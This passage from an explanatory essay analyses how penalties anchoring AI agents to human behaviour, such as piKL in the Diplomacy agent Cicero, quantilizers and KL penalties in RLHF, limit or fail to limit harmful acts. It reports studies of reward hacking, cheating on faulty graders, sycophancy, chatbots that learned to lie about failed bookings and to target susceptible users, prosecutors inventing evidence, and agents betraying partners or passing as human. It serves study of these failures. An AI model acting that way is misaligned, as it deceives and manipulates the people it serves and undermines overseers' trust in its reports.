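With a budget of 1 nat, the formula limits the agent's probability of an act to about 12% if people commit it once in a million decisions, and to 57% if they commit it 5% of the time. These limits are slightly too high; solving the first inequality exactly gives just under 10% and 56%. The table shows the exact limits for three budgets.

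| How often people commit the act | Limit at 0.1 nats | Limit at 1 nat | Limit at 5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 56% | 100% |
| 1% | 8% | 36% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 22% | 80% |
| One in a million | 1% | 10% | 41% |

An agent reaches these limits only if it uses its whole budget on the one act. But the limit falls slowly as the act becomes rarer, because it depends on the logarithm of p. At 1 nat, an act that is 50,000 times rarer in human play has a limit only about six times lower. Once the budget reaches ln(1/p), the agent can commit the act every time. This threshold is 3.0 nats for an act that people choose 5% of the time and 13.8 nats for one they choose one time in a million.

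### Ordinary moves and extraordinary plans

The divergence between two ways of playing a whole game equals the expected sum of their divergences on each turn, so small departures add up. Suppose a plan takes ten moves, and people make each one 30% of the time after making the earlier ones. People then carry out the whole plan in about one game in 170,000 (0.3^10).

If a plan takes ten moves and people make each one 30% of the time, an agent that makes each move 60% of the time carries out the plan in one game in 165, or 1,024 times as often as people do. Its divergence from human play on each turn is only 0.6 ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7), or 0.19 nats, and the total is at most 1.9 nats. No single move would look odd, since people make each of them almost a third of the time. piKL penalizes the divergence on each turn separately and sets no limit on the total.

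### How much piKL and Cicero exclude

piKL doesn't have a fixed budget on a single turn either. It charges λ points per nat, so the agent departs from the anchor as far as the extra score justifies. The theorem that Jacob and colleagues proved caps the divergence in the long run at D/λ, where D is the range of possible scores. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, so D is 1.

At λ = 0.1, the cap on divergence from human play is 10 nats. At λ = 0.003, the value Cicero used to choose its own moves, the cap is 333 nats. A cap that high would let an agent always choose an action that people choose once in 10^145 decisions, so the theorem rules out almost nothing at this setting.

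The theorem allows for the worst case, in which an unusual move turns certain defeat into certain victory. The limit is tighter for a single decision, because λ times the divergence can't exceed the score the agent gains over copying the anchor. If that gain is 0.05 and λ is 0.003, the divergence can be at most about 17 nats, which would still let the agent always choose an act that people choose once in 17 million decisions.

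When choosing its own move, Cicero adds λ ln τ(a) to each action's predicted score. If people in some position keep a promise 95% of the time and break it 5% of the time, Cicero breaks it when the predicted gain from doing so exceeds 0.003 × ln(0.95/0.05), or about 0.009.

An equal share of a seven-player game is 0.143, so this threshold is about 6% of an average score. Suppose the players hold 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 1 centers. In a draw, each player's score is the square of its center count divided by the sum of all the squares, so the leader scores 64/200, or 0.320. If the leader takes a center from the player with three, its score rises to 81/212, or 0.382. This gain of 0.062 is seven times the threshold, so a betrayal would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of capturing the center by 15 percentage points. Even an order that people choose once in a million decisions needs a predicted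 gain of only 0.041.

The threshold probably varied during a game. Cicero's planner multiplied its λ values by a factor that rose with uncertainty about the outcome, and by a further factor of ten on the first turn. If this scaling also applied to the final choice, the threshold fell to about 0.002 in positions where the outcome was most certain.

The 5% is also only an example. In the 2024 games with Cicero, people marked 2% to 5% of their messages as lies, but a lie in a message isn't the same as a broken promise on the board. The anchor predicts what people do in a given position after a given conversation, and people presumably break more promises when they gain by it. The penalty for betrayal is therefore likely to be weakest in the positions where betrayal is most tempting.

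The program that Jacob and colleagues built also has a limit that doesn't depend on λ. It considers at most 30 likely actions for each player and can't play any other action, however good. If it simply drew those 30 at random from the anchor, an action that people choose 5% of the time would be on the list 79% of the time. The chance would be 26% for a 1% action, 3% for a 0.1% action and 0.003% for a one-in-a-million action.

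The list therefore limits rare acts far more tightly than the penalty does. But it was meant to save computation, and Cicero's designers loosened it by proposing some of its 35 candidates with a policy improved by self-play, so that Cicero wouldn't miss strong moves that people seldom find. The list also does little to stop a betrayal that people commit fairly often.

### Quantilizers

Stricter limits exist in theory. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one in a paper on agents she called quantilizers, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). She was concerned that an agent that maximizes a score will ignore anything its designers left out of it. For example, an agent tasked with making money on the stock market would disregard whether it causes a crash.

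*When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1 and human play as the base, it always picks from the best-scoring tenth of the choices people usually make. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is in human play, so the quantilizer causes at most 1/q times as much harm on average as human play does. No policy with the same cap on likelihood scores higher, because the quantilizer raises the best actions to the cap first.

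A KL budget limits an average over everything the agent might do, while a quantilizer limits each action separately. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence falls between the two. It is the average of π(a)/τ(a) over the agent's own actions, minus 1, so an unusual action counts in proportion to this ratio instead of its logarithm, as it would under KL. If a human would take an action with probability p, a χ² budget of C limits the agent's probability of taking it to p + √(C p(1 − p)).

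A quantilizer with q = ½ has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from its base and a χ² divergence of 1. The table shows how common an act could become under each kind of limit at those budgets.

| How often people commit the act | KL limit of 0.69 nats | χ² limit of 1 | Quantilizer with q = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 27% | 10% |
| 1% | 28% | 11% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 17% | 3% | 0.2% |
| One in a million | 7% | 0.1% | 0.0002% |

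The stricter limits can leave an agent little room to improve. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that training an agent to imitate only its successful attempts amounts to improving the score under a χ² limit. This method never makes the agent worse, but it may improve the agent very little.

piKL also limits each act, since its formula multiplies an action's probability by at most exp(D/λ). If λ is as large as the whole range of scores, no act becomes more than 2.7 times as likely. At λ = 0.003, the multiplier can have 145 digits.

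The part of Cicero closest to a quantilizer was the value filter on its messages. Because the filter kept at least five of the eight candidates and picked among them at random, it could make a message at most 1.6 times as likely as it would have been without the filter. This limits how much the filter could have favored falsely reassuring messages, but it doesn't limit the effect of the planner, which chose the plan that the messages were about.

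A quantilizer's guarantee weakens over many turns. If an agent uses q = ½ on each of ten turns, a ten-move plan can become 2^10 times as likely, as in the example with the 30% moves. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the policy, but it has to assume that costs are independent.

The guarantee is also relative to the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* argues that a teacher may forget to penalize some failures but is unlikely to overlook mistakes they often make themselves. This is reasonable when the base is a careful person doing a task well, but less reassuring when it is a crowd of Diplomacy players, who often make false promises.

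### Penalizing where an agent ends up

Small departures can also take an agent into situations that people rarely enter. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied this as a cause of reward hacking, in which an agent does well on its training score, or proxy, but badly at what its designers wanted. They assume only that the proxy correlates with the true goal in situations a base policy visits.

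In one traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. But an agent that maximized average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

A penalty for departing from the base policy's actions may not prevent harmful outcomes. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, one policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy because the proxy reward included the cost of insulin. That small change left the patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

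Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize the difference in how often the two policies visit each situation and what they do there. Let G_proxy and G_true be the agent's gains over the base policy on the proxy and the true goal, measured in standard deviations, and let r be the correlation between the two. They prove that

G_true ≥ (1/r) [G_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

where χ² is the divergence between the situations and actions of the two policies. If the right-hand side is above zero, the agent has improved on the base policy. They also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a guarantee of this kind.

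The table shows the true reward that their agents earned in four environments, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
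| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented a collapse in all four environments, but in the pandemic and glucose environments it left the agent not meaningfully better than the base policy. These results are somewhat optimistic for every method, because the researchers report each one at the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which a designer normally can't measure.

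For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. The small difference in the last row comes from using χ² instead of KL and is within the variation between training runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two penalties to differ once language models started holding long conversations and using tools. Their objection already applies to piKL, which penalizes actions turn by turn in a many-turn game.

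Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, reply that this guarantee is weak if the proxy is as misleading as the assumed correlation allows. They train an agent to do as well as possible under the worst true goal with that correlation. The objective still penalizes the χ² divergence between visited situations, but it subtracts the square of the agent's average proxy score from the divergence and uses a different weight. Their agents had better worst-case returns than the earlier method's across the environments they tested. Their proof also shows that any such method stops working in situations the base policy never visits, because the correlation implies nothing about the true reward there, which could be arbitrarily bad.

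### When the anchor is itself an imitation

Developers use the same penalty to train language models. A model first learns to imitate human writing by predicting text. Reinforcement learning then trains it to give answers that score higher. The scores often come from a reward model, a network trained to predict people's ratings. A KL penalty keeps the model close to how it was before reinforcement learning.

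*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that the best policy under this objective has the same form as piKL's. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A large enough reward can therefore make any action likely, unless the original model gives that action zero probability.

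In games and in language models, the penalty measures departure from a learned imitation of people, not from people themselves. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this undermines the penalty. Imitation training minimizes D_KL(people‖imitator), which increases only slightly when the imitator allows things that people never do. If the imitator gives a 1% chance to an action people never take, this adds only about 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator incurs no penalty, but its divergence from people, D_KL(agent‖people), is infinite.

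Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives simpler ones more weight. The argument runs as follows:

- For any hypothesis that fits the data, there is another under which people behave identically until some event that has never happened before, and then do whatever earns the agent the most reward.
- The data can't rule out the second hypothesis, because the event is new. If describing it takes Δ more bits, the imitator must give it at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
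- An agent can therefore wait for the event and switch to a nearly optimal plan for its reward. It pays a one-time cost of roughly Δ bits, however long the plan lasts.

Collecting more data helps only because more of the simple events have then already occurred, so the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly with the amount of data than any computable function that tends to infinity.

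The researchers then looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher, and the original model played a student. The agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive each of the student's replies sounded. A constant penalty per token (a word or piece of a word) for departing from the original model was hard to tune, because the agent either ignored it once it found a good strategy or never learned anything. The researchers instead gave the agent a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for departures over the whole conversation.

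With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and gets a reward of 0.5. Once both sides had been silent for a few turns, the original model predicted more silence, so the agent diverged from it mostly in the first few replies and hardly at all afterwards. With 10 nats, the agent learned the same behavior but followed it less consistently.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the agent had probably departed further from human behavior than from the model of it. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89%.

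In longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more frequent at 20 nats, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think about total divergence instead of divergence per token.

They acknowledge that the theorem describes an unrealistic algorithm and that their experiment confirms only parts of the argument. In the experiment, silence was simple and earned a high reward, but it wasn't simple because it earned a high reward, whereas the theorem relies on that connection. The clones in Hanabi and Diplomacy agents are much cruder than an ideal imitator, but they share the relevant weakness, which is that their predictions in unfamiliar positions are guesses. An agent can reach such positions through many small departures from human play. The short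 list of candidate moves gives some protection, because it rarely includes a move to which the clone assigns a tiny probability.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a different anchor that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any plausible hypothesis about people. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, an agent that stays within a KL budget of this anchor also stays within that budget of the real people. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an anchor for a large model. The agent may also need help often at first, and an agent that must stay close to people can't become radically better than them.

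### When the score is wrong

A penalty makes the agent balance closeness to human play against score, so errors in the score also matter. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked how large these errors can get before a KL penalty stops helping. Raising an output from a tiny probability q to a larger probability α adds about α ln(α/q) nats to the KL divergence. Whether the gain in score outweighs the added penalty depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

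Suppose that in human play, the chance that an output's score is too high by more than t points is 1/t². Errors above 10,000 points then occur once in 100 million outputs. An agent that produces such outputs 0.1% of the time raises its average score by 10 points, and its KL divergence from human play is 0.001 × ln(0.001/10^−8), or about 0.012 nats. Choosing still rarer outputs gives the same gain with even less divergence. If the chance of a large error instead falls as e^−t, gaining 10 points this way requires a divergence of about 10 nats.

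Kwa and colleagues prove the general version. When errors are heavy-tailed, as in the first case, some policies earn an arbitrarily high score with almost no divergence while doing no better at the true goal than the original model. When errors are light-tailed and independent of the true goal, weakening the penalty produces arbitrarily large real gains. (This assumes that the true goal has no upper limit.)

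The two reward models tested in the paper looked light-tailed. A search for token sequences with unusually high rewards found that using the best one 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The paper warns that real errors are probably not independent of the true goal and that future rewards may have heavier tails.

Capping the reward prevents this failure, and Diplomacy scores can't exceed 1. But when λ is small, modest errors in estimated value can still outweigh the penalty. For example, if Cicero's value network overestimated one move by 0.05, the error would outweigh a penalty of 17 nats.

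### Recent experiments with language models

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (October 2025) describes the per-token KL penalty as a widely adopted defense against reward hacking. It proposes a looser constraint, which uses a representation inside the reward model to compare the trained model's outputs, as a group, with those of the original model. The aim is to prevent hacking while leaving the trained model freer to improve.

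*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training toward solutions where small changes to the model have little effect on the reward, rather than keeping the model close to a reference model. It does this because reward models tend to be more accurate in those regions. The method did better than a KL penalty in a range of experiments, including one in which a language model graded math answers and the trained model could learn to fool the grader.

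The same work found that periodically resetting the reference point of the KL penalty to the current model also led to regions where the reward was more accurate. With resets, though, the penalty only keeps each stage of training close to the one before, so the final model can end up far from the original.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (October 2026) shows that a stronger penalty can prevent learning as well as unwanted behavior. The researchers trained a model on coding problems with a faulty grader, which accepted a solution if a test function written by the model ran without an error. Without a penalty, the model cheated in 49.8% of cases when given the same prompt prefix as in training. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but the model's accuracy stayed within 3 points of what it had been before training, so it had learned little. The designers of Diplodocus and piKL3 faced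 the same tradeoff in games and chose weak penalties.

All these experiments concern exploits that the original model rarely produces. A penalty offers much less protection when the unwanted behavior is already common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small numerical example with a fixed set of possible outputs, where the base policy's average true reward is 0.31. When a penalized policy is optimized for one faulty score, its true reward first rises to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 as optimization grows stronger.

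When another faulty score overrated an output that the base policy could easily reach, the true reward fell from the start. A method that allowed only bounded changes to the base policy did no better, reaching a true reward of 0.04 while the faulty score rose to 0.87.

A penalty for departing from human play also does little to prevent false promises in Diplomacy, because the human games contain many of them. If people break 5% of their promises, an agent that broke 10% would diverge from the human model by only 0.02 nats.

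## Do agents trained on models of people learn to steer them?

A false promise in Diplomacy helps the player who makes it only if it changes what the other player does. An agent can learn to influence other players this way only by training with partners who respond to what it does, so what it learns about steering people depends heavily on the model of people it trains with.

### Partners that respond

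The cloned Overcooked player that Carroll and colleagues used as a training partner had no memory, so an agent could nudge it by standing in its way or leaving an object within reach, but could not teach it a habit or win its trust. Beyond such nudges, the agent could exploit little except the clone's errors.

An agent has much more opportunity to steer a model that predicts a person's next choice from everything that has happened so far. In a ten-round game, an investor receives 20 units each round and sends some of them to a trustee. The amount sent triples, and the trustee returns as much as it likes. If a simulated investor sends 10 units every round whatever happens, the trustee earns the most, 300 units, by never returning anything.

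Now suppose the investor starts by sending all 20 units, continues as long as it gets half of the tripled sum back, and otherwise stops for good. A trustee that keeps everything in the first round earns 60 in total. The best strategy is to return half for nine rounds and keep everything in the tenth, which earns 330. The same learning algorithm would therefore learn simple greed with the first investor, but with the second it would learn to keep the investor's trust until the last round and then betray it.

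Agents trained in Overcooked show a similar pattern. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents that had a memory but no component built for modeling partners. The agents still learned internal representations of their partners' abilities. Structured representations of this kind emerged when the agents could influence what a partner did by controlling who got which task.

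### Adversaries trained on records of human choice

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether an agent that learns to steer a model of people can also steer people. Their method has three steps:

- A small network with a memory learns from records of people doing a task under normal conditions. It predicts each choice from the person's earlier choices and rewards.
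- The researchers freeze this network and use reinforcement learning to train a second one, the adversary, to push the simulated person toward a target.
- The adversary then runs the task for new participants. In two of the three experiments, the first network followed each person's choices and passed the adversary its estimate of the person's state.

In the first experiment, participants repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes saw a smiley face, worth one cent. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but it could decide when. The model learned from 484 people, and the adversary then faced 157 others, who chose its target square 70% of the time. Simulations suggest that the adversary placed the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to choose it, so people rarely saw them.

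The steering depended on knowing how people learn. An adversary trained against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, got that algorithm to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but got the model of people to choose it only 58.1% of the time.

The second experiment asked participants to press a key when they saw a common shape and to hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only choose the order of the 350 trials and received no information about how each person was responding. The 139 participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

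The third experiment used the investor game, with participants as investors and the adversary as trustee. One adversary, trained to maximize its own earnings, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. With 209 participants, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Another adversary, trained to equalize the two players' earnings, left a smaller gap than the other trustees did, with 155 participants. It also made large early repayments when investments were low, to encourage bigger ones.

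None of these adversaries had an anchor to human behavior. In the first two tasks they had no human role to imitate, since a computer normally sets the rewards and the order of trials. An anchor to human trustees was possible in the third, but it might not have changed much, because many people would think of being generous early and selfish at the end.

The model's accuracy was a more obvious limit. The first adversary steered simulated people 76.4% of the time and real people 70% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues think this gap may come partly from differences between the two groups of participants. They kept the model very small, with at most ten memory cells, to reduce bad predictions in situations the records didn't cover.

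### Leading a partner to a better plan

Influence can also help the person. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained Overcooked agents to improve their partners' play. Offline reinforcement learning uses only recorded games. The researchers recorded 20 ordinary games between people and five in which one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients to counters. The other player didn't know about this reward.

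They then changed the scoring. In one kitchen, a soup was worth double if the agent's human partner delivered it, and in another, if it contained only tomatoes. Ten people played with each kind of agent, for 30 games per kitchen. The agent scored higher than a behavioral clone, a clone of only the ten best recordings, and a Fictitious Co-Play agent. In one game it put a plate on a counter near its partner and walked away, and the partner dropped an onion to plate the soup. No recorded player had done this on purpose, but some had put plates down by mistake and others had picked up nearby plates. The algorithm combined the two behaviors.

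In another experiment, the agent also estimated its partner's current strategy from recent moves. It learned to block the way to the onions when the partner was heading for them, and to stop once the partner turned to the tomatoes. This agent scored higher with people than one that ignored the partner's strategy. With a scripted partner that always fetched onions, all the methods did about equally well, so the gain with people came from changing people's behavior. Hong and colleagues also point out that scores were much higher in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence because every game starts with empty pots.

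These agents did have an anchor. The training method, conservative Q-learning, adds a penalty for each recorded state s and human action a:

α [ln Σ_b exp Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)],

where Q is the estimated score of an action and α is the weight. If π_Q is the policy that picks actions in proportion to exp(Q), the penalty is exactly −α ln π_Q(a | s). That is the behavioral cloning objective, so α plays much the same role as λ in piKL.

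The anchor keeps the agent from overrating actions that nobody tried, which matters when the agent can't practice. The agent still learned to influence people in ways the recorded players had not, because each step of its plan was ordinary. Pure cloning, which is equivalent to an infinitely strong anchor, scored lower.

### Chatbots trained on user approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of training a language model on its users' approval. Other language models simulated all the users and rated replies from 1 to 10. Each round of training used the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

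The chatbot learned harmful behavior within a few rounds. It encouraged simulated users who sought support for gambling, drug use or theft. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot told the user that the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about one. It left out the dangers when users asked whether to try something risky.

Most real users would not reward such replies, so the researchers reran the therapy conversations with a mixed population. Even when only 2% of users would approve of harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to identify them from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with the rest. It could also identify them by an arbitrary cue, such as a favorite color. When the two groups' opening descriptions were identical, the chatbot had to infer the type of user from the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of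 conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

Training began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already trained for safety that rarely did any of this. The training algorithm, KTO, also compares how likely the model is to give a reply with how likely a reference model is to give it, which loosely ties the model to its earlier behavior. Neither safeguard was enough to prevent the behavior, and neither was mixing in standard safety examples, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in the booking task the chatbot began talking users out of booking instead of lying to them.

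Targeting also makes an average KL budget less useful. If a chatbot departs from its original behavior by 20 nats with 2% of users and not at all with the others, the average departure is only 0.4 nats. A penalty applied to each conversation would count all 20 nats, but the chatbot would still depart that far if those users' approval raised its reward by more than the penalty lowered it.

Two later studies found related effects without any approval ratings from individual users. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. This happened even though the models were told to stay truthful.

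*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used 1,221 historical trials from London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence. A language model played the prosecutor and tried to persuade another model, the juror, over three turns. The prosecutor was rewarded for raising the juror's stated probability of conviction, with a small bonus for correct formatting. It received no reward for staying close to the original model.

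With a juror who started at 10%, training a small model raised the average gain in the juror's belief from 49 to 86 percentage points, close to the maximum of 90. Invented evidence rose from about one claim per game to more than six. A prosecutor trained with a neutral juror invented evidence in 73% of games, and one trained with the stubborn juror did so in nearly all of them. Honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from fabrication. The best results came from combining instructions about acceptable strategies, a little training on honest examples, and a penalty for each dishonest strategy.

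### Does a stronger anchor help?

*ToMAP* (2025) rewards a persuader for changing a simulated listener's attitude and subtracts a KL penalty for departing from a reference model. The effect of the penalty's strength on unwanted behavior is easier to see in theory.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyzed sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to endorse a user's false belief. Let p be the probability that the original model endorses the belief. After training with anchor strength λ, that probability changes by

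p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(reward/λ) over endorsing replies, m₀ is the same average over all other replies, and Z is the average over both. If the anchor is strong, the change is roughly p(1 − p)/λ times the difference in average reward. Sycophancy therefore grows if the reward favors it, and barely changes if the original model almost never shows it.

That protection disappears when the anchor is weak. Suppose every reply that endorses the false belief scores one point higher than every other reply. The table shows how often the trained model then endorses the belief.

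| λ | Original model endorses 20% of the time | Original model endorses 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 40% | 0.27% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 13% |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% | 96% |

A stronger anchor would reduce sycophancy here, but it would also reduce useful learning. Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction, which subtracts just enough reward from endorsing replies to stop them from becoming more common. The amount is λ ln(m₁/m₀), which is one point in this example. The resulting policy is the closest to the ordinary trained model among all policies that don't increase sycophancy. The correction requires a way to recognize the behavior, and subtle steering is harder to recognize than agreement with a known falsehood.

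Sometimes no anchor strength λ makes an honest plan the agent's best choice. Suppose an honest plan improves an agent's score by 0.10 and diverges from the anchor by 2 nats, while a manipulative plan improves it by 0.30 and diverges by 3 nats. The manipulative plan has the highest penalized score when λ is below 0.10. Above that, the penalty outweighs either plan's gain, so the agent keeps copying the anchor.

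*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a test of this kind in four small grid worlds with faulty rewards, using a penalty on the situations an agent visits, as Laidlaw and colleagues had proposed. The test was whether, for some λ, a policy trained on the true reward would rank above both the safe starting policy and one that exploited the fault. With a KL penalty and one type of policy, a suitable λ existed in all ten training runs in one world and in none in the other three. With another type of policy, it existed in 40% and 50% of runs in two worlds and in none in the others. These worlds contained no people to steer, but the same difficulty arises whenever manipulation earns more reward than honest help and isn't much further from the anchor.

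### Telling welcome influence from manipulation

The agent that put a plate near its partner and the chatbot that encouraged theft both learned to change what someone did. Under the definition used here, the difference is whether the person would object to the method if they saw it. Few cooks would object to having a plate put near them. Blocking a partner's way to the onions is less clear, because it raised the team's score but gave the partner no explanation, and the scores don't measure whether partners minded.

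*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation in a more testable way, as an AI system covertly steering a user toward a hidden objective. It describes an interface that discloses manipulative tactics during a conversation, and uses changes in users' beliefs to measure whether disclosure counters the tactics' effect. Good arguments also change beliefs, so a change alone can't identify manipulation. Whether the change survives disclosure is more informative.

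Another approach limits the agent's effect on the person rather than its departure from human behavior. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied recommenders, which can raise engagement by shifting users' tastes toward ones that are easier to satisfy. They trained a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They then compared the predicted preferences with two baselines, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations.

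The training objective adds up three estimates of how much a user would value the chosen items, one each for the user's current preferences, initial preferences and preferences after random recommendations. A recommender therefore gets less reward for items that appeal only to tastes it has created. The table shows results with simulated users when the researchers had access to the users' true preferences. "Short-term" recommenders maximize immediate reward, and "long-term" ones use reinforcement learning to maximize total reward.

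| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender earned the most engagement by moving users toward tastes their earlier selves would not have shared. The penalty prevented most of this shift but reduced engagement by about 30%. As expected, the penalized agents scored better on the other two measures, since they trained on them. More usefully, the penalty still worked when the recommender trained only with the learned model of users.

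Choosing a baseline requires judgment. Random recommendations only crudely approximate how tastes would develop naturally, and penalizing any departure from that baseline would also discourage good teaching. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting both the size of each change in a person's preferences and the total change over time, relative to a baseline that depends on the setting, such as a human tutor in education.

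These penalties also need a model of how people change, the kind of model that Dezfouli and colleagues used to exploit people. Errors in that model can make a harmful recommender look better than it is. When Carroll and colleagues evaluated the unpenalized long-term recommender with their learned model, its total over the three measures was 8.91, but the true total was 6.33. The penalized recommender still ranked higher under the learned model.

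## Does playing like a human make manipulation harder to notice?

People are better able to resist manipulation that they notice. A human-anchored agent could hide both that it is a machine and that it has a scheme, such as planning an attack while promising support. A human liar hides only a scheme. People can discover either fact about an agent without discovering the other. For example, a clearly labeled chatbot can still mislead people who have read the label.

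### Passing as a person

Bakhtin and colleagues report that none of Cicero's 82 opponents across 40 league games sent a message during play suggesting that they thought they were facing an AI. After one game, a player remarked in the chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the other players in the league still didn't identify Cicero as an AI.

Cicero didn't stand out, but this doesn't show that it would withstand scrutiny. Its opponents had no particular reason to look for a machine, and a player with doubts had little to gain by voicing them in a five-minute negotiation. In a 2024 study by Wongkamjan and colleagues, players who were warned that a computer was taking part could usually identify Cicero by the end of a game. Bakhtin and colleagues expect longer negotiations to be a harder test, because players discuss their plans in more detail.

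People seem to recognize machines more easily by their words than by their moves. According to Brown and colleagues, players who tried to identify the agent in the team's earlier no-press games often couldn't. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) offered 647 people a bonus for telling ChatGPT's decisions in simple two-player games from human ones. Participants could do so only when they also saw written reasons for the decisions. ChatGPT wasn't anchored to records of people playing these games, so an agent may need no special training to look human when it has only a few possible moves.

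In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues added pauses to hide which players were agents, so the disguise came partly from the experimenters. The pauses were longer before moves the agents were less certain about. The baseline agent, which had no human-model penalty, paused in the same way, so the experiment doesn't link passing as human to the penalty.

### Planning for anonymous games

Cicero's planner relied on its opponents not knowing which player it was. It assumed that players' anchor strengths (λ) came from a range of values, but chose its own moves with a single low value. One of Cicero's developers has explained that this difference makes sense only in games where players are anonymous and come from a large pool. People in such games have to consider that any opponent might retaliate if betrayed, so the agent benefits from a reputation for retaliating without having to build one.

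The developer wrote that if everyone knew from the start which player was the agent, the planner should assume that the other players also expect the agent's actual, low λ. The agent would then vary its moves more and be harder to exploit. So disclosure would change how the agent should play as well as how people treat it.

Suppose that people in some position break a promise 5% of the time, and that breaking it would raise a player's expected score by 0.05. Under the piKL formula, a player with λ = 0.1 breaks the promise about 8% of the time. Cicero, with λ = 0.003, breaks it almost every time, because the gain is well above its threshold of 0.009. A partner who expects a player with λ = 0.1 would therefore estimate the risk of betrayal at about 8% when it is nearly certain.

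Passing as a person helps an agent hide a scheme when its partner's expectations fit people but not the agent. Nobody has measured how much Cicero's real partners misjudged it. Some people also betray their partners for small gains, and Cicero's model of other players allowed for that.

### What disclosure costs

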